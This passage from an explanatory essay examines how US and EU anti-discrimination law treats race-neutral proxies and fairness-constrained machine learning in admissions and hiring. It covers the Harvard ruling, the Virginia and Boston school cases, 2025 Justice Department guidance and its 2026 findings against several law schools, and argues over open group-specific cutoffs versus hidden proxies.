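The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds public universities, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination by any institution that takes federal money. Ho and Xiang note that in 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants a fixed bonus of 20 points on a 150-point scale, but it let the university's law school use race more flexibly. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) rejected race-based admissions programmes that lack measurable objectives and a meaningful end point, count race against some applicants or rely on stereotypes.

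Universities may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, but the Court warned, in a passage Fagan quotes, that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Universities may also still use neutral factors such as income, languages and parents' education, even though these correlate with race. In Fagan's view, whether this is legal depends on why the university uses them. A college that marked down applicants for combining high test scores with volunteer work, in order to admit fewer East Asian students, would break the law even if it never recorded anyone's race.

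Two lawsuits challenged neutral admissions criteria that selective public schools had adopted partly to increase diversity. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school. Staff did not know applicants' race, but the Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the plan, partly because Asian American applicants still received more than their proportionate share of offers. Later that year another appeals court upheld a Boston plan that allocated most exam-school places by postcode. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear either case, over dissents from Justices Alito and Thomas.

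The disagreement in the Virginia case is partly about the baseline. Asian American pupils did well relative to their share of applicants, but much worse than under the previous admissions policy. Studies of hidden proxy effects use the second kind of baseline, so a court following the Virginia ruling could accept every number in such a study and still find no unlawful effect. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the cases leaves those rulings in place but does not endorse them. Fagan notes that the lawfulness of such plans is in question after the Harvard ruling.

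In July 2025 the Justice Department took a stricter line in guidance for recipients of federal funding. The guidance treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an institution chose it because it correlates with race or sex, or applied it in order to favour a group. Its examples include targeting particular areas or institutions because of their racial make-up. The guidance does not bind courts, and it fits poorly with the Virginia ruling. A DLP would be especially exposed under it, because the training procedure changes the weights according to how they affect each group's results. A preference for low-income applicants, like the one simulated for Chicago's Walter Payton school, would be easier to defend if the school could show that it wanted poorer pupils regardless of their race.

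By late 2026 the department had used this view to accuse several universities of discrimination. In August it told Duke University's law school that personal essays and first-generation status had served as proxies for race, according to the Associated Press's *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). At the end of that month, George Washington University was the latest institution on Higher Ed Dive's list, *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026). In September the department issued a finding against Berkeley's law school, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Berkeley Law Is Racially Biased In Admissions*. On 1 October the Justice Department (2026) announced that UCLA's law school had discriminated against white and Asian applicants in admitting three successive classes. These are an agency's findings, not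 court judgments. In Duke's case the department said it was seeking a settlement.

Some of the evidence against Duke is statistical. The department says that Black and Hispanic applicants were much more likely to get in than white and Asian applicants with the same credentials. It also says that in 2024 and 2025, rejected white and Asian applicants had a higher median score on the law school admission test than admitted Black applicants did. That second result could not occur at a school that admitted people on test scores alone, but it does not show what else the school considered. Chicago's neighbourhood tiers, which ignore race, produced a wider score gap between groups than a racial quota with nearly the same diversity would have. A large gap could therefore come from separate standards by race, neutral criteria that stand in for race, or neutral criteria that a school values for other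 reasons.

### Purpose, effect and reliance

Legal challenges differ in what they require, and a finding that a model relies on a proxy helps more with some than with others.

| Type of challenge | What the challenger must show | What evidence of a proxy effect adds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs on a job test | The employer altered scores or cutoffs by sex or race | Little, unless a court treats an inferred group like a recorded one |
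| Disparate treatment in hiring | A decision against someone because of sex or race | A list of decisions that the constraint changed |
| Disparate impact in hiring | A gap in outcomes, with no business necessity or with an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative | A clue to which features cause the gap |
| Neutral admissions criteria under equal protection | A racial purpose and a disproportionate effect | Evidence of effect, but not of purpose |

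Fagan's lending example comes closest to making a model's reliance on a feature the central issue. A bank finds that a change of surname and the number of joint accounts predict default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, neither feature predicts anything further, which shows that both were proxies for divorce. The rules Fagan describes still do not automatically bar the two features. Whether the bank may use them depends on its intent and on whether other variables would predict default equally well with less effect on divorced people.

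A statistical proxy effect does not prove intent, because a model can pick up a proxy that its designer never noticed. In a disparate learning process (DLP), by contrast, the designer's wish to equalise outcomes is written into the training objective, so there is little doubt about the purpose. The open questions are whether the law forbids that purpose and who lost a place because of it. The tests of neural networks and the comparisons of selected applicants can help with only the second question.

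Lohaus and colleagues say that the EU allows more latitude than the United States in correcting indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact. Any such latitude has limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented.

Proxies can also be used to exclude people. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe a company that wants to avoid dark-skinned people and finds a combination of car model, postcode and year of birth that mostly picks them out. An investigator who measured only the correlation could not tell whether the company was using that combination to exclude people or to include them.

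### Open thresholds or hidden proxies

Lipton and colleagues prefer that decision-makers use separate cutoffs openly, both for accuracy and because an applicant can see which standard applied. Ho told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that blindness to group membership "can often be a significantly inferior solution" to awareness of it. Under the Constitution, a government body that classifies people by race must use narrowly tailored means. Ho and Xiang argue that a DLP that gives up accuracy for no gain in fairness may fail this requirement, even though it looks more neutral than separate cutoffs.

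*Big Data Affirmative Action* goes further and proposes algorithms that measure discriminatory harm and automatically correct only that harm, for instance by raising women's pay. It argues that this would be legal. Pay is an easier case than hiring, however, because an employer can raise one person's salary without cutting another's, whereas every correction displaces someone when there are eight posts to fill.

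Open thresholds raise concerns beyond existing statutes because they apply a group label to every applicant. Kim notes that some Supreme Court justices have worried that racial classifications demean individuals and deepen hostility between groups. Bent thinks courts concerned with such effects may care how visible a correction is and whether people can tell who gained or lost by it. That could favour the more obscure method, but obscurity seems a poor reason to choose it, since the woman with 79 is no better off if she can't find out why she lost her post.

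Kim takes a middle position, arguing that a model may lawfully use race at the time of decision in some cases, for example if unstable housing predicts reoffending for one group but barely does for another. The model would then weigh unstable housing differently for each group without aiming at any particular selection rate. This could correct misranking that neither a group-blind model nor separate cutoffs can fix, though the 1991 ban is still an obstacle for job tests.

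Separate cutoffs have the stronger case on accuracy and openness wherever the scores rank people soundly within each group. But showing that a DLP is a covert and less accurate version of separate cutoffs does not make separate cutoffs lawful. A judge persuaded by the comparison could just as well forbid both. Lohaus and colleagues accept this and call for legislation that would explicitly permit fair machine-learning methods.
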